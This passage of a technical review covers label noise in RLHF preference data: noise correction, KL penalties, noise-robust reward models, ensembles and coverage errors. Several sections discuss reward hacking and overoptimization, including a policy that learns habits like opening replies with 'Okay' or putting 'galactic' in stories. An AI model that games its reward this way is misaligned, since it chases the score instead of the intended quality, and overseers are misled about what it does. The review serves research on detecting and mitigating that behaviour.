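Noise correction widens the reward margins, so an unchanged penalty has less effect relative to the reward. At a clean probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted margin is 1.05 without correction and 2.20 with it. The table shows the resulting policy when the starting model gives the two answers equal probability.

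| Reward | Penalty weight | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.5 | 89% | 0.35 |
| Corrected | 0.5 | 99% | 0.63 |
| Corrected | 1.05 | 89% | 0.35 |

With only two answers, a larger penalty weight undoes the whole effect of the correction.

If there are many possible answers and their rewards are normally distributed under the starting model, the best policy's KL divergence from that model is s²/(2λ²), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. On close pairs, noise correction multiplies the reward margins by k = 1/(1−2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so it multiplies the divergence by k² and the distance d by k. At a flip rate of 0.2, the divergence becomes about 2.8 times as large.

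The reinforcement learning curve shows how much this can reduce the gain. Suppose a developer has tuned the penalty so that training with the uncorrected reward stops at the peak. If correction only rescales the reward, the policy moves k times as far, and a fraction k(1 − log k) of the peak gain remains, whatever α and β are.

| Flip rate corrected for | Distance multiplied by | Share of the peak gain that remains |
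|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 5 | none (worse than the starting model) |

The loss is small at low flip rates because the curve is flat near its peak. It would also be smaller if the correction improved the ranking, which would raise the whole curve. A developer whose penalty was already too strong would benefit from the extra distance, but that benefit would be unrelated to label noise, because a smaller penalty would have achieved the same.

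A fair test compares corrected and uncorrected rewards at the same distance from the starting model, for instance by training with several KL penalty strengths and plotting the gold reward against the KL divergence. This is easy with best-of-n sampling, where the distance depends only on n. The scale of the reward may matter little in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected rescaling to have no real effect on their runs, most of which had no penalty, because their optimizer adjusts for the size of the loss. Some training methods divide each reward by the standard deviation within a group of answers, which cancels any uniform rescaling.

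The same problem arises in DPO, even though it has no separate reward to rescale, because a loss that requires wider margins also requires a policy further from the starting model. A higher final score can therefore come from a better ranking or just from more optimization. This ambiguity affects Raj's policy test of PEBS, the win rates of RE-PO, and the gains from backward correction in the sentiment test by Chowdhury and colleagues.

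### Policies trained on noisy labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much uncorrected label noise reduces alignment performance. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of summaries and chatbot answers, with between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on these labels using DPO, and used the gold model to compare the trained model's outputs with the starting model's.

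Up to a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training with 45% of the labels wrong still produced a policy that beat the starting model more than half the time, while training on purely random labels produced one worse than the starting model.

Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three types of label noise: uniform errors, Bradley-Terry draws (which go wrong mainly on close pairs), and labels from a reward that contained random errors. At a given noise rate, the type made no significant difference, but it strongly affected whether filtering helped. Keeping only pairs whose margin implied a confidence of at least 0.8 discarded more than half the data, yet it clearly improved the policy under the Bradley-Terry and random-reward-error noise. It did not help with uniform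 errors, which are as common on lopsided pairs as on close ones. The filter also calculated confidence from the gold reward, which developers do not have.

A stronger KL penalty generally did not help and sometimes hurt, possibly because wrong labels already shrink the margins, so the uncorrected policy moves less. A corrected loss would have tested this explanation, but the experiment did not include one.

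*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) measured whole optimization curves in a much larger experiment. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The gold reward at the best n grew roughly in proportion to √log M, apart from a constant, where M is the number of comparisons.

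This pattern held when sampling labels from a Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them, though the formula fit slightly less well. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with noise. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. These fits describe the shape of the growth and don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward.

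The altered labels in that experiment reflect close calls, not recording errors, so there was no flip rate to correct for. The results show that a reward model can learn from very inconsistent labels when the inconsistency follows the assumed rule, but the experiment did not test what happens when a tenth of the labels are wrong on pairs where one response is clearly better.

According to the theory in the same paper, the KL budget should grow with log M, so label flips should reduce it. If a flip rate of 0.2 cuts the effective number of comparisons by a factor of 2.8, as it does for close pairs, the recommended budget falls by log 2.8, or about 1. Correcting the reward without retuning the penalty has the opposite effect, because it lets the policy move farther from the reference policy.

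### A reward model built to resist noise

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents BNRM, a reward model designed to limit the effect of noise without estimating it. BNRM calculates each reward as a weighted sum of features. Neither the features nor the weights can be negative, training pushes most of them toward zero, and the model treats both as uncertain. The idea is that a reward with few active features is less likely to reflect accidental patterns, such as a preference for longer responses.

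BNRM remained fairly accurate in tests where some training labels were deliberately flipped. With 25% of its 40,000 training comparisons flipped, a 2-billion-parameter BNRM ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a separate benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the figures were 78.3% and 61.5%.

Duan and colleagues do not mention planting any flipped labels in their policy tests. They compared three reward models using best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. The answers selected by one ordinary reward model had the highest scores from their own reward model but the lowest from a gold model. BNRM's choices stayed closer to the gold reward. Since n fixes the distance from the starting policy in best-of-n sampling, this is good evidence that BNRM ranks answers better, but not that it is robust to wrong labels.

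Duan and colleagues also used BNRM to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension, account for most of the larger gain. In a small human comparison, two experts preferred the first trained policy to its starting model in 51% of judgments and the starting model in 31%. This suggests the training helped, but the comparison didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward, so we can't tell how much BNRM contributed.

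### Ensembles and pessimism

A flip rate describes the labels, but a reward model can also be wrong about particular answers. Optimization pushes the policy toward answers with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. An ensemble of reward models can expose some of these mistakes, because its members may score those answers differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine five models. The table applies them to two answers.

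| | Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Answer Y | 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The average favors Y. The other two rules favor X, because they are pessimistic and treat disagreement as a reason for a lower score.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of their proxy reward models had 44 million parameters. In some runs, they mislabeled 25% of the 46,000 training pairs. They trained all five members of each ensemble on the same labels, varying only the random initialization and the order of the data.

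When Coste and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the simple average still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this larger penalty noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

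Ensembles thus helped more when labels were noisy, even though they don't use the flip rate. Combining them with a corrected loss would require new settings. If correction multiplies every score by 1.67, it multiplies the variance by 2.8, so with unchanged coefficients, the variance penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward and the KL penalty becomes weaker. Using the ensemble's lowest score avoids the variance problem, because rescaling doesn't change which answer has the highest minimum.

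An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much this matters. If J models have errors with variance v and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

v(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 50%. The upper bound on the quality lost by picking the top-scoring of n candidate answers depends on this remaining variance and grows as √log n.

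Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect the shared error from the models' scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where long answers really are that much better. Disagreement between models is therefore a poor guide to systematic label errors, since models trained on the same mistaken labels tend to learn the same mistake. Telling whether long answers are better or just overrated requires outside evidence, such as careful human judgments of a sample of answers.

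Training each member on different labels removes part of the overlap. Barla and colleagues split the preference data into separate parts, train one DPO policy on each, and favor answers to which every policy gives a fairly high probability. An isolated wrong label then directly affects only one policy, and the others can outweigh it, but a bias common to all annotators is still present in every part of the data.

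The PEPO method outperformed DPO on several language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. It can also provably match any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every possible policy. The proof applies to small problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and it assumes Bradley-Terry labels without additional flips.

### Errors that no flip rate repairs

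Coverage is a separate problem from label noise. Imagine a dataset in which no answer is longer than 300 words, the longer answer is usually better, and annotators never make a recording error. A reward model trained on it may learn to favor length and give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words, even though the data contain no information about answers that long. Because the flip rate is zero, forward and backward correction leave the reward unchanged, and the policy learns to write needlessly long answers.

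Pan and colleagues argue that policy optimization amplifies the errors that noisy labels cause, but they offer this as motivation and do not measure it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguish two mechanisms. In the first, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed with variances V_gold and V_error, each additional point of proxy reward brings an average gain in gold reward of

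V_gold / (V_gold + V_error).

If true quality and the proxy's noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5, each one-point gain in proxy reward brings an expected gain of 0.67 points in gold reward. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls. In the second mechanism, optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the actual decline in gold reward mainly to this second mechanism.

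Flipped labels reduce the information in a dataset, and policies overoptimize more against reward models trained on fewer comparisons. A reward model trained on noisy labels may therefore become unreliable sooner as the policy moves away from the data. Correcting for the flip rate fixes the average size of the margins, but it does not recover the lost information.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) shows what happens when a policy moves beyond the point where its reward is reliable. A 35-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, each with a reward from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to human preferences. The paper's method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads a sample of answers and looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and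 a judge then lowers the reward of answers that show them. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks.

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | Dynalize, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

When the policy was optimized against the reward model alone, the reward kept rising as the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues did not measure label noise, so its contribution is unknown. But uniform label flips do not systematically favor particular words, so correcting for them would not remove a preference for "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found did not prevent the problem.

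The usual remedy for poor coverage is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and update the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward. They derived this from their curve by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test it. The added term offsets the losses that β describes but does not change α, so the effect of random error in the reward stays the same.

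Developers can find out which problem they have by asking careful annotators to judge two random samples of pairs, one from the original dataset and one from the optimized policy. If the corrected probabilities match the careful judgments on the first sample but not on the second, a better estimate of the flip rate will not help. If they don't match on the first sample, the noise model or the fit of the reward needs attention before the policy is optimized further.
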